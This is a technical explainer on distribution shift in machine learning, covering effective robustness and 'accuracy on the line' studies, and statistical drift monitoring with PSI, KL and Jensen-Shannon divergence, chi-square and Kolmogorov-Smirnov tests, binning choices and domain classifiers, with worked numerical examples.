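| Models | ImageNet as the only ID test | Two ID tests |
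|---|---|---|
| CLIP trained on YFCC | 2.6 | 0.8 |
| CLIP trained on LAION | 6.0 | 0.0 |
| Downloaded CLIP models trained on LAION, left out of the fit | 22.6 | 1.3 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, since the models in the first two rows helped determine the prediction they were compared with. Almost all of a 22.6-point advantage disappears. However, the small average advantage that remains includes a 7.5-point lead on ImageNet-R, which consists of artistic renditions of objects, so "no effective robustness" is slightly too strong for these models.

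A line that predicts accuracy under shift from in-distribution (ID) accuracy can fit well overall and still be an unfair reference for some groups of models. On CIFAR-10.2, a single line based on CIFAR-10 accuracy fitted 148 models with an R² of 0.981, but models trained on ImageNet averaged 3.9 points above it and models trained on CIFAR-10 averaged 1.7 points below. R² can be close to 1 despite such gaps when the models differ widely in accuracy. Using two ID tests instead of one reduced the gap between the two groups to about 1.3 points.

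The adjustment does not lower the accuracy of CLIP models on sketches, so an operator who needs to classify sketches should still choose the model that classifies them best. The adjustment matters to someone who wants to know why a model does well, for example before paying to copy its training method. It requires knowing what each model was trained on, which many developers keep private. If a model was trained on web images, those images may already include the sketches in the "shifted" test.

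### When higher ID accuracy goes with lower OOD accuracy

On some shifts, the trend reverses. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2023), Teney, Lin and colleagues took ten networks trained on Camelyon17 and retrained the last layer of each with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the retrained versions with higher ID accuracy had lower OOD accuracy. The differences in ID accuracy were small, but the pattern became obvious when they used a training method designed to produce varied models.

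Earlier studies could easily have missed this trade-off. When Teney and colleagues plotted all ten networks together, using only the versions trained for ten passes, the points formed a vertical band with no visible trade-off. They also found reversals in four of five other datasets. In one of these, the model classifies research abstracts from a later period. In another, Waterbirds, the designers deliberately swapped the usual backgrounds of two kinds of bird in the test data.

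A developer who saves only the version with the best ID accuracy can therefore discard the version that works best after the shift. Finding that version requires labelled data from shifted conditions, with a separate set of such data for the final test. On Camelyon17, however, methods that use extra knowledge of the task have beaten both the highest ID accuracy and the highest OOD accuracy from these experiments, so the trade-off isn't a fixed limit.

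*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2024) identifies one way that higher in-distribution accuracy can come with lower accuracy under shift. A large network can fit all its training labels, including the wrong ones. The features that determine the correct label can't explain a wrong one, so the network memorises it using "nuisance" features irrelevant to the task, such as background texture. Each of these features gets only a small weight and does little harm on in-distribution data, but a shift may push many of them in the same direction at once, and their combined effect can then cause errors.

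Suppose a model classifies an image correctly with a score of +2, where any score below zero is wrong, and gives a weight of 0.05 to each of 100 nuisance features. If a shift adds independent random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 to each feature, the changes mostly cancel. The score stays near 2, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and almost never falls below zero. If the noise has mean −0.5 instead, the expected score falls by 100 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5, to −0.5, and the model is wrong 84% of the time.

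Sanyal and colleagues proved a general version for linear classifiers. When the nuisance weights are large enough and the shift pushes against them, the chance of error on such an image is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where

Γ = n(τγ − C/n)² / (2σ²M²)

Here, n is the number of nuisance features in use, τ and M are the smallest and largest magnitudes of their weights, γ is the average push against them, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score. With the numbers above and C = 2, Γ is 0.5 and the guaranteed minimum error is 39%, well below the actual 84%. With 200 nuisance features, the guaranteed minimum rises above 99.9%. More training data may not help, because a larger dataset with the same rate of wrong labels has more wrong labels to memorise. In a simulation with noisy labels, adding data raised ID accuracy and lowered OOD accuracy.

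The proof requires the shift to be in a direction that opposes the model's weights. Miller and colleagues instead assumed in their simplified theory that the shift has a random direction unrelated to the models. With many features, the effects of such a shift nearly cancel, so the linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted data still holds. Both results are correct, but they apply to different shifts.

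Sanyal and colleagues trained more than 400 networks on a version of FMoW, a satellite image dataset, with an artificial link between region and label. With clean labels, in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy were positively correlated. The correlation became negative when they corrupted labels with a probability of 0.5 and trained the networks until they fitted every label. It stayed positive, though weaker, when they used the same corrupted labels with early stopping, smaller networks or stronger constraints on the weights. These results support the view that fitting wrong labels can reverse the correlation, but few real datasets have so many. Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, also found in theory and in synthetic tests that label noise makes misleading features more harmful. On real benchmarks, however, methods that resist such noise did not reliably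 beat ordinary training, and Qiao and Low conjecture that the problem may be milder in practice.

### Whether a benchmark that follows the line can test robustness

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that helps on the training data but is unreliable elsewhere. Accuracy on the line is common, and some researchers took this as a sign that spurious correlations seldom do harm. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the benchmarks are at fault, because most contain no shift that would make such a correlation harmful.

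Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with chest X-rays. A model trained to detect collapsed lungs learned to look for chest tubes, which doctors insert after diagnosis. If the X-rays from a second hospital also show treated patients, looking for tubes raises accuracy at both hospitals. Models' accuracies at the two hospitals then rise together, and the test can't reveal that the models would miss a collapsed lung in an untreated patient. To expose the shortcut, the test data must break the link between tubes and collapsed lungs. More generally, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, the non-causal correlations must reverse, or become much weaker relative to noise, in the OOD data. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive trend between in-distribution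 and OOD accuracy.

A missing trend doesn't prove that a benchmark tests for shortcuts, because it can have other causes, as the Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 shows. A benchmark that follows the trend is still a fair test of the shift it contains. FMoW, for example, follows it closely and still reveals a large loss of accuracy in Africa. Testers who kept only the benchmarks where the trend fails would be selecting for harmful shortcuts, so they could not estimate how common these shortcuts are. The argument of Salaudeen and colleagues is strongest against the narrower claim that a model is free of shortcuts if it scores highly on a benchmark that follows the trend.

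Another reply is that a correlation which holds across all the new data isn't spurious. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) answer in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that it can still harm part of the population. For one task, their OOD test set was 71,433 chest X-rays from a hospital system absent from the training data. On the full set, models with higher ID accuracy did better (correlation 0.86). They then used an algorithm to search for a subset on which such models did worse, and found one with 55,000 images, 77% of the total (correlation −0.60).

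They measured that correlation on models that were not used to find the subset, so it is not just a chance pattern in the models that were. The difficulty of the images alone does not explain it either, because the correlation was near zero on the most frequently misclassified images. The size of such subsets varied a lot between benchmarks. The largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or below covered about 47% of the test comments in CivilComments but only 6% of the sketches in PACS, an object recognition benchmark.

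Better models can do worse on 77% of the images and still do better overall if they gain enough on the rest. Suppose a new model loses 2 points on those images and gains 15 on the others. Its overall accuracy rises by 0.23 × 15 − 0.77 × 2, or about 1.9 points. A correlation of −0.60 measures how consistently accuracy falls in the subset, not how far, so the loss per patient could be small. The subset is hard to recognise in advance. One group of lung-lining conditions was only slightly more common in it than in the full test set, at 68% against 61%. That difference is too small for a hospital to use in deciding which patients' scans need a second look, but it is a reason to check accuracy separately for patients with those conditions.

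### What to report

Miller and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a robustness method report both ID and OOD accuracy and plot the new model on a scatter plot with relevant reference models. The reference models should have the same training data as the new model, or the tester should use a separate ID test set for each training dataset. A developer with few models can make more by training the same network on different fractions of the data, as Shi and colleagues did. Some reference models should have lower ID accuracy than the new model and some higher, so that predicting its OOD accuracy doesn't require extending the fitted line beyond them.

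For the model in the earlier example, a compact report might contain these entries. The reference set and the worst group are invented too.

| Result | Example |
|---|---|
| ID accuracy | 80.0% ± 1.8, on 2,000 images |
| OOD accuracy | 70.0% ± 2.0, on 2,000 images |
| Effective robustness | 3.5 ± 3.2 points, relative to 40 models with the same training data; R² = 0.97 |
| Scatter of the reference models | Standard deviation of 1.5 points around the line |
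| Worst group | 58% ± 7, on 200 images taken at night |

These margins include only the random error from sampling images, so the tester should also report any variation between sites and training runs. When the reference models don't fall along a line, effective robustness has no sound baseline, and the report should show the scatter plot instead of an effective robustness figure.

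## Measuring drift in one feature with PSI and KL divergence

When labels are scarce after release, the simplest check on a model's inputs examines one feature at a time, such as income or image brightness. The operator sorts the feature's values into bins and compares each bin's share of the production sample with its share of the reference sample. KL divergence and the population stability index (PSI) each combine those comparisons into a single number.

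### From KL divergence to PSI

Let p_j be the share of the reference sample in bin j, and q_j the share of the production sample. The KL divergence of production from reference is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q_j ln(q_j / p_j)

It is zero when the shares are identical and positive otherwise. Exchanging p and q usually gives a different number, KL(p‖q). PSI is the sum of the two:

PSI = KL(q‖p) + KL(p‖q) = Σ (q_j − p_j) ln(q_j / p_j)

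The two sums combine so neatly because ln(p/q) is minus ln(q/p).

Suppose a lender chose five income bins that each held 20% of the reference sample. Among new applicants, the shares from the lowest bin to the highest are 15%, 18%, 20%, 22% and 25%.

| Bin | Reference | Production | q ln(q/p) | p ln(p/q) | PSI term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 15% | −0.0432 | 0.0575 | 0.0144 |
| 2 | 20% | 18% | −0.0190 | 0.0211 | 0.0021 |
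| 3 | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | 22% | 0.0210 | −0.0191 | 0.0019 |
| 5 | 20% | 25% | 0.0558 | −0.0446 | 0.0112 |
| Total | | | 0.0146 | 0.0149 | 0.0296 |

The two KL values nearly agree here because every change is small. They differ more when a bin is rare in one sample. A bin that grows from 0.1% to 5% adds 0.196 to KL(q‖p) but subtracts 0.004 from KL(p‖q). In *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, Ba (2026) therefore prefers KL(q‖p) for finding new kinds of input and KL(p‖q) for finding kinds that have disappeared; PSI responds to both.

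The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) compares each sample with their average, a_j = (p_j + q_j)/2:

JS = ½ KL(p‖a) + ½ KL(q‖a)

In the example it is 0.0037. For small changes, JS is about an eighth of PSI, but it can never exceed ln 2 (about 0.693), while PSI has no upper limit.

Whether a value can be compared with a published cut-off depends on how the software calculates it. Using base-2 instead of natural logarithms makes every figure 1.44 times as large. The name "symmetrised KL" is also ambiguous. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, and Ba both use it for PSI, but Ba's general formula for a symmetrised divergence averages the two directions, which for KL gives half of PSI.

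### Where the 0.10 and 0.25 cut-offs come from

By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 means moderate change, and above 0.25 means significant change that requires action. Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues (2023), in *The Population Resemblance Statistic*, trace this rule to a 1994 credit scoring textbook by E. M. Lewis, who also coined the index's name. Lewis gave the cut-offs in an example and did not connect them to sample size or a statistical test.

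*Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) reports that a high PSI at a bank can lead to an internal investigation or a Federal Reserve audit, yet banks used the PSI benchmarks without reference to their false alarm rate or statistical power.

The cut-offs also vary. *Metric Hub* treats a change above 0.2 as significant. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2025) gives 0.02 for moderate drift and 0.10 for significant drift, so the lender's 0.030 would count as moderate. These numbers may come from another use of the same formula. Credit analysts also use it to measure how well a feature separates borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted. They call the result the information value, and its customary cut-offs are 0.02, 0.1 and 0.3.

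If a normally distributed feature's mean shifts but its standard deviation stays the same, PSI calculated without binning equals the square of the shift in standard deviations, as a formula in *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* shows. A PSI of 0.10 then corresponds to a shift of about 0.32 standard deviations, and a PSI of 0.25 to a shift of 0.5.

Because PSI grows roughly with the square of the shift, an operator who compares each month only with the month before can easily miss slow drift. A feature that moves by 0.2 standard deviations a month has a monthly PSI of 0.04, which stays below 0.10. After five months it has moved a full standard deviation, and its PSI against the original reference sample is 1.0. The operator should therefore keep the original sample as at least one of the references.

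### How large PSI is when nothing has changed

Two samples from the same population rarely have exactly the same share in every bin, so PSI is usually above zero even without drift. For small differences, each bin's term (q − p) ln(q/p) is close to (q − p)²/p. Without drift, sampling error makes the average of (q − p)² about p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/m), where n and m are the sizes of the reference and production samples. Each bin therefore adds about (1 − p)(1/n + 1/m) to PSI on average. The shares add up to 1, so with r bins the average PSI without drift is about (r − 1)(1/n + 1/m).

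Yurdakul and Naranjo worked out the full distribution. If nothing has changed and the samples are large enough,

[nm/(n + m)] × PSI

follows a chi-square distribution with r − 1 degrees of freedom. With five bins, it exceeds 9.488 only 5% of the time, so an operator who raises an alarm above that value has a false alarm rate of 5%.

With 200 applicants in each sample, nm/(n + m) is 100 and the lender's statistic is 3.0, far below 9.5. Two samples of that size from the same population would have an average PSI of 0.04, above the observed 0.030, so there is no evidence of drift. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the same shares give a statistic of 148. Chance can't plausibly explain that, although a PSI of 0.030 still counts as little change under the rule of thumb.

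The table gives the PSI that unchanged data would exceed 5% of the time.

| Items in each sample | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.190 | 0.338 | 0.603 |
| 200 | 0.095 | 0.169 | 0.301 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 0.034 | 0.060 |
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0034 | 0.0060 |

With ten bins, a PSI cut-off of 0.10 has a 5% false alarm rate only when each sample contains about 340 items. With 100 items in each, PSI would exceed 0.10 about 83% of the time even if the distribution had not changed.

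Ba simulated the test with five categories and found a false alarm rate of 5.8% with 100 items in each sample and 5.1% with 500. The usual advice is to have an expected count of at least five in every bin of both samples. When the reference is so large that its shares are practically exact, the statistic simplifies to m × PSI. A common mistake is to use that version with two samples of equal size, which doubles the statistic and, Ba found, raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 32%.

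The chi-square law also assumes that the items are independent. If 200 production records come from 50 customers with four near-identical records each, the sample contains little more information than 50 records, and a calculation with m = 200 will produce too many alarms.

Potgieter and colleagues simulated the fixed cut-off of 0.25 with an exactly known reference and bins of equal size.

| Production items | No change, 5 bins | No change, 10 bins | True PSI of 0.1, 5 bins | True PSI of 0.1, 10 bins |
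|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.3% | 23.6% | 25.4% | 54.6% |
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.9% | 8.7% | 25.1% |
| 200 | 0% | 0% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| 500 | 0% | 0% | 0.01% | 0.03% |

The false alarms in the first row are a real fault that matters because some bank portfolios have fewer than 100 borrowers. The low figures in the last row are weaker evidence against the rule, since a cut-off of 0.25 should not trigger an alarm when the true value is 0.1. Potgieter and colleagues count them as missed changes, but anyone who wants an alarm at 0.1 can lower the cut-off.

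In *On testing the hypothesis of population stability for credit risk scorecards*, du Pisanie and Visagie (2020) found no false alarms at larger sample sizes. They drew a million samples without drift at each of four sizes from 1,000 to 1,000,000, using ten bins, and PSI never reached even 0.10. They object that nobody chose this false alarm rate. An operator might still accept it if changes below 0.10 are too small to matter.

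### A detectable change and a large one

The chi-square test checks whether the two populations differ at all, while the size of PSI describes how much they differ.

Ba gives the example of a banking chatbot that received 5,000 messages in each of two weeks. Questions about account balances rose from 25% to 33% of the total, and three of the other four categories shrank. PSI was 0.036, and the test statistic was about 90, against a cut-off of 9.488. Ba calls the rule of thumb "doubly misleading" because it classes this as a little change. But Ba's own scale also classes the change as small, and Ba writes that it is no emergency, so the label is wrong only if someone reads "little change" as "no change".

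An interval for PSI shows both the size of the shift and its uncertainty. In the lender's example with 10,000 applicants in each sample, Ba's variance formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.020 to 0.039. The change is real, but even the upper end is well below 0.10. With 200 applicants in each sample, the data are consistent with anything from no change to a PSI of about 0.09.

A larger PSI doesn't necessarily mean more harm either. The model from the first section is right on 95% of group A and 75% of group B, and the normal mix is 90/10. If the mix moves to 80/20, PSI is 0.08 and accuracy falls by 2 points. If it moves to 98/2, PSI is 0.14 and accuracy rises by 1.6 points. The formula gives extra weight to proportional changes in small groups and doesn't use the model's error rates.

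PSI also cannot distinguish a change in people from a change in their records. *A Critical Review of Existing and New Population Stability Testing Procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes a new lender that checks everyone's credit history for marketing. The check adds one credit enquiry to every customer's record, so a scorecard that uses enquiries as a warning sign rates them all as riskier, although nobody's finances have changed.

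### How much data the test needs

Power depends on the true PSI multiplied by nm/(n + m). When drift is small, the test statistic approximately follows a noncentral chi-square distribution, whose mean is higher than the ordinary chi-square's by that product. If the lender's shares are the true ones, 200 applicants in each sample give a power of only about 24%, so the absence of an alarm at that size was very weak evidence against drift. With five bins, 80% power requires a product of about 11.9, or roughly 810 applicants in each sample.

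The factor nm/(n + m) is always below the size of the smaller sample. With a reference sample of 300, we would detect this change only about 66% of the time, even with unlimited production data. It is therefore worth storing a large reference sample.

Ba states this noncentral chi-squared distribution but also includes a table of simulated power that contradicts it. For five categories, 1,000 items in each sample and a KL divergence of 0.010, the test's power is 28% in the table but about 72% under the distribution. The distribution is a long-established result, so it is safer to use for planning.

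Ba's planning formula is for a different test, which checks whether the estimated divergence is at least about two standard errors above zero. For the lender's example, the formula gives about 2,150 applicants in each sample, more than twice as many as the chi-square test needs. An operator who only wants to know whether the shares have changed can use the smaller sample size.

### Finding the bins that changed

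After an alarm, the operator needs to know which part of the feature's distribution changed. PSI is a sum with one term per bin, so the terms show how much each bin contributes. In the lender's example, the lowest bin contributes 49% of the total and the highest 38%.

Ba proposes a similar breakdown of the likelihood-ratio statistic G, which follows the same chi-square law as the scaled PSI when nothing has changed. With O for the observed count in a category and E for the count expected if both samples had the same shares, the category's contribution is

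g = O_ref ln(O_ref / E_ref) + O_prod ln(O_prod / E_prod)

and G is twice the sum of these contributions. For the chatbot, balance questions account for 61% of the total. Ba suggests naming every category whose share of the total exceeds 2/r, which is 40% with five categories.

This default is too strict for the lender's data. It would flag the lowest bin but not the highest, although both changed by five percentage points. The plain difference q − p shows whether a category grew or shrank. Ba also writes that the sign of a contribution shows this, but with two samples the contribution can't be negative, and in the chatbot example the shrinking categories have positive values too.

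Locating a change takes more data than detecting one. When Ba simulated drift in two of five categories, the method identified exactly those two 61% of the time with 500 items per sample, 83% with 1,000 and 98% with 5,000.

### The number, edges and order of the bins

Many teams use 10 or 20 bins without giving a reason, but the number of bins can determine whether PSI shows a change. In an example from Du Pisanie and Visagie, ten bins each hold 10% of the data at first, and their shares then change to 5%, 15%, 5%, 15% and so on. PSI is 0.275, a significant change by the rule of thumb. If neighbouring bins are merged in pairs, each of the five new bins holds 20% both before and after the change, so PSI is 0.

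Finer bins can reveal changes that coarse ones hide, but they need more data to detect the same change. Suppose the lender splits each income bin in two and both halves change in the same proportion. PSI stays at 0.030, but the cut-off for the test statistic rises from 9.5 to 16.9. With 1,000 applicants in each sample, the statistic is 14.8, which is enough for an alarm with five bins but not with ten.

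A common way to set the bin edges is to divide the reference sample into equal parts. *Harbormaster* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in shipping data, uses up to ten bins with edges at the reference deciles and leaves the outermost bins open, so that values outside the reference range still fall into a bin. The operator should store these edges and use them for every later comparison, because edges recalculated from each new sample move with the data and can hide the drift.

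Ba argues that fixed categories avoid the known problems with binning. They do keep PSI symmetric, since swapping the samples no longer changes the bin edges, but a fixed bin for incomes from 20,000 to 40,000 still hides a move from one end of that range to the other. Such a move can affect a model that uses exact income, but not a scorecard that uses only the income band. Du Pisanie and colleagues recommend checking both the grouped and the ungrouped data, because movement within a band may be an early sign of movement between bands.

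PSI also does not depend on the order of the bins, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. If the lender's five production shares were rearranged to 25%, 15%, 22%, 18% and 20%, PSI would still be 0.030, although the steady move towards higher incomes would be gone. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, depends on the order and is 7 percentage points for the original shares and 5 for the rearranged ones. Tom's version of PSI does not use bins and distinguishes movement along a numeric scale from reshuffling among categories.

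*Harbormaster* reports drift when PSI is at least 0.25, or when PSI is at least 0.1 and the p-value of a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is below 0.05. The second condition sensibly requires a change to be both large and unlikely to be chance. The first doesn't check for chance, and in simulations by Potgieter and colleagues, PSI was often 0.25 or more with 50 items and ten bins even when nothing had changed.

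### Empty bins

If a bin is empty in one sample, its PSI term contains the logarithm of zero or a division by zero, and PSI is infinite. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* reports an extreme case in which only 4 of 1,800 simulations gave a finite PSI. The simulations used a reference sample of 1,000, production samples of 50 to 1,000, and automatically chosen bins. Many involved large shifts, and the bins were narrow, so equal-frequency bins would have done better. But equal-frequency bins can also be empty when samples are small. With ten equal bins and 30 production items, at least one bin is empty by chance about 37% of the time.

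Software handles empty bins in several ways, and the choice affects the total. Suppose a bin holds 50 of 1,000 reference items and none of 50 production items. This happens by chance about 8% of the time when the distribution hasn't changed. The table shows what that bin contributes to the total under each method.

| Treatment of the empty bin | Contribution |
|---|---|
| None | Infinite |
| Replace the zero share with 0.000001, as in *Harbormaster* | 0.54 |
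| Replace it with 0.0001 | 0.31 |
| Add 1/(n + m) to both shares inside the logarithm | 0.20 |
| Use Jensen-Shannon instead, multiplied by 8 to match PSI's scale | 0.14 |
| Leave the term out, as Potgieter and colleagues do | 0 |

The rule of thumb classifies the same data as anything from no change to significant change. The very small floor is the riskiest choice. If one of *Harbormaster*'s deciles is empty in production, that bin alone contributes 1.15, more than four times the alarm level. Leaving the term out has the opposite problem, because a bin that has truly emptied then adds nothing to the score.

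Merging sparse bins before looking at the production data is the simplest remedy. Where that isn't possible, the operator can simulate the cut-off, as du Pisanie and Visagie do. The operator draws several thousand production samples from the reference shares, calculates PSI for each with the chosen treatment of empty bins, and sets the cut-off at the value that 5% of the PSI values exceed. If the reference sample is small, the simulation should redraw it too. Any treatment that gives finite values then has close to the intended false alarm rate, although the treatments still differ in power.

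If a category, such as a product code, appears in production but never occurred in the reference data, the model had no chance to learn about it. The monitoring system should report the new category directly to the operator rather than through a small increase in PSI.

### Changes in how features combine

Checking each feature separately can miss a change in the relation between features. Suppose that in a lender's reference sample, 40% of applicants have both high incomes and large debts, 40% have neither, 10% have only high incomes, and 10% have only large debts. In production, each of these four groups holds 25% of applicants. Half the applicants in both samples have high incomes and half have large debts, so PSI is exactly 0 for each feature. PSI calculated over the four groups is 0.42.

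The share of applicants with large debts and low incomes has risen from 10% to 25%, which can matter a great deal to a model. *Measuring data drift with the unstable population indicator* suggests adding up the one-feature values for data with many features, but the sum doesn't detect this change because each value is zero.

Binning all the features jointly soon becomes impractical, because ten features with five bins each have almost 10 million combinations, nearly all of them empty. A more practical check is to compare the correlations between features. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) reports the size of the difference between the two correlation matrices alongside PSI. Such a check would detect the change in the lender's case, where the correlation falls from 0.6 to 0. It would miss changes that leave every pairwise correlation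 the same, so tests on many features at once are the more general solution.

### Proposed replacements for PSI

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the easiest substitute. It stays finite when a bin is empty, and its square root satisfies the triangle inequality, so the distance from January to March is at most the sum of the distances from January to February and from February to March. PSI lacks this property, which is why the earlier example could have small monthly values but such a large overall one.

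Sudjianto and Burakov still prefer PSI for monitoring because they consider it more sensitive than Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, but for small changes the two measures differ mostly in scale. When nothing has changed, 8 × [nm/(n + m)] × JS follows the same chi-square distribution as the scaled PSI. For the lender's data, this statistic is 2.9 with 200 applicants in each sample and 147 with 10,000, compared with 3.0 and 148 for the scaled PSI. Ba gives the formula as 8m × JS, which is correct only for a fixed reference. With two samples of equal size, it doubles the statistic, the same mistake Ba warns about for PSI.

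The Population Resemblance Statistic (PRS), proposed by Potgieter and colleagues, replaces the PSI formula with Σ (q_j − p_j)²/p_j. More importantly, it tests the change against a tolerance δ, which the operator sets as the largest acceptable change in any bin's share. The result is green for an acceptable change, amber for closer monitoring, or red for rebuilding the model. In principle this is what an operator needs, because a real but tolerable change no longer sets off an alarm merely because the sample is large.

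The recommended setting for δ undoes much of that benefit. Potgieter and colleagues tie δ to the sampling error, so a bank would tolerate less change as its sample grows. The tolerance is 4 percentage points with 50 borrowers in five bins, but 0.15 points with 10,000 borrowers in 20 bins. In one of their bank portfolios of that size, a PSI of 0.0045 was rated red.

A comparison of the PRS with PSI on 20 cases from a South African bank used chi-square cut-offs at the 10% and 1% levels for PSI. The two methods gave the same colour in 9 cases. But those cut-offs are for two estimated samples, while the PRS treats the reference as exactly known. If the PSI colours are recalculated from the published values with the cut-offs for a known reference, the methods agree in 16 of the 20 cases. The PRS with its recommended settings therefore behaves much like an ordinary significance test.

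An operator can avoid this by choosing δ for practical reasons and keeping it fixed. With 10,000 applicants and a known reference, a tolerance of 5 points puts the boundary for red at a PRS of about 0.058, so the lender's data, with a PRS of 0.029, would pass. A tolerance of 2 points puts the boundary at about 0.012, and the data would fail. The amber zone would need new settings, since its two boundaries cross in samples this large. Individual bins can also change by more than δ and still pass, because the test allows for nearly all the bins changing by δ at once. With 20 equal bins, a transfer between only two of them can reach about three times δ.

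Sudjianto and Burakov keep PSI and add a standard error:

SE = √{ Σ (p_j − q_j)² × (1/N_j + 1/M_j) }

where N_j and M_j are the numbers of reference and production items in bin j. They then divide PSI by this standard error and treat the result as a normal variable, with a high value as evidence of drift. Neither step is sound for monitoring.

The formula treats the differences p_j − q_j as known, although they are estimated from the same counts as its other terms. For small changes, this makes the standard error about half as large as it should be. With 10,000 applicants in each sample, the formula gives a standard error of 0.0024 for the lender's PSI, while Ba's formula, which includes the sampling error in the differences, gives 0.0049.

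The test has a worse problem when nothing has changed. As Ba explains, the usual standard error of a divergence then shrinks to zero, so the normal distribution no longer applies. The ratio of PSI to Sudjianto and Burakov's standard error becomes roughly the square root of the chi-square statistic. Raising an alarm when this ratio exceeds 1.645 is meant to give false alarms 5% of the time, but would give them about 61% of the time with five bins and 97% with ten. With 200 applicants in each sample, the lender's ratio is 1.71, which raises an alarm even though the chi-square test gives a p-value of 0.57. Standard errors are useful for an interval around a PSI that is clearly above zero, but the chi-square test should be used to determine whether there is any drift.

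Du Pisanie and colleagues suggest overlap, a measure that is easier to explain to people who don't work with statistics. It is the sum, over all bins, of the smaller of the two distributions' shares. In the lender's example it is 15 + 18 + 20 + 20 + 20 = 93%, so 7% of the applicants would have to change bins for the two samples to match. Overlap depends on the choice of bins, as PSI does, and falls below 100% by chance in small samples, so it also needs a simulated cut-off. But a manager can judge whether 7% of applicants is a lot, which is hard to do with a PSI of 0.030.

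## Testing for drift in many features, images and text

PSI works on one feature at a time, but a small colour photograph contains thousands of pixel values, and a prompt to a chatbot has no columns. Operators usually test such data for drift by reducing each input to a few numbers, such as the model's predicted probabilities, and then running a two-sample test on those numbers.

### Why raw inputs make a poor comparison

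When a tester compares every pixel separately, a real change may barely show in any single pixel. If the share of dog pictures doubles, the top-left pixel will be about as bright as before. Separate tests also miss changes in how features combine, as PSI did with the lender's incomes and debts.

Testing all the pixels together has a different problem, because most joint tests depend on the distances between items, and with many features those distances ordinarily vary by much more than drift changes them. Suppose the features are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and drift shifts the mean of the production sample by a total distance of 2. With 10 features, the squared distance averages 20 between two reference items and 24 between a reference item and a production item. With 3,072 features, the number of values in a 32 × 32 colour image, the averages are 6,144 and 6,148. The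 difference is still 4, but individual squared distances have a standard deviation of about 157.

*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) reports that the power of such tests falls as the number of features grows, if the underlying difference doesn't grow too. More data can make up for this. In *On the High-dimensional Power of Linear-time Kernel Two-Sample Testing*, Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2014) proved that the power of one fast test approaches 100% if the sample size grows faster than the number of features and the signal-to-noise ratio stays constant. Photographs are also a less extreme case than the example, because neighbouring pixels vary together.

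### Testing one number at a time

After the reduction, the simplest option is to test each remaining number separately. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test uses the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two samples:

D = max_z |F_ref(z) − F_prod(z)|

F(z) is the share of a sample at or below z, and D is the largest gap in F(z) between the two samples. At the 5% level, the test raises an alarm when D exceeds about 1.358 × √[(n + m)/(nm)], where n and m are the sample sizes. For two samples of 200, the cut-off is 0.136. Suppose a classifier gives "truck" a probability of 0.1 or less for 40% of 200 reference images and 55% of 200 production images. D is then at least 0.15, so the test raises an alarm.

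A classifier with ten classes gives ten such numbers, and testing each at 5% would cause too many false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which raises the cut-off to about 0.173 for ten outputs. At that cut-off, the truck result alone no longer triggers an alarm. For the 784 pixels of a small greyscale image, the cut-off would be about 0.228, so testing raw pixels takes nearly three times as much data as a single KS test to detect the same gap.

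If the monitor records only the predicted class, the chi-squared test applies. It compares each observed count O with the count E expected if both samples had the same class shares:

X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Suppose a classifier labels 200 reference images as 100 cats, 60 dogs and 40 birds, and 200 production images as 80 cats, 60 dogs and 60 birds. The expected counts in each sample are 90, 60 and 50, so X² is 6.2. This is just above the 5% cut-off for three classes, 5.99, so the test signals drift.

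### Training a classifier to find the difference

The tester can also train a second model, called a domain classifier, to tell reference items from production items. The tester trains it on half of each sample and tests it on the other half. If the two distributions are the same, the classifier performs at chance, and the number of correct predictions among n held-out items follows a binomial distribution with probability ½. For large samples, *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) approximates the accuracy with a normal distribution of mean ½ and variance 1/(4n).

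With 100 held-out items from each sample, guessing gets about 100 of the 200 right. If the classifier gets 116 right, the p-value is about 0.014, which is the probability of getting 116 or more right by guessing. Rabanser and colleagues use a two-sided version, which also counts accuracy far below 50% as evidence of a shift and doubles the p-value to 0.028.

The held-out set needs equal numbers of items from both samples. With 9,800 reference items and 200 production items, a classifier that always predicts "reference" would be right 98% of the time without having learned to tell the samples apart.

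*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* lists two weaknesses of the method. Part of the data goes to training, so the test cannot use the whole sample, and counting correct answers makes the result coarse. With only ten held-out items, the classifier has to get at least nine right for a p-value below 0.05, because random guessing gets eight or more right 5.5% of the time. The false alarm rate is then about 1% instead of 5%, which reduces the test's power.

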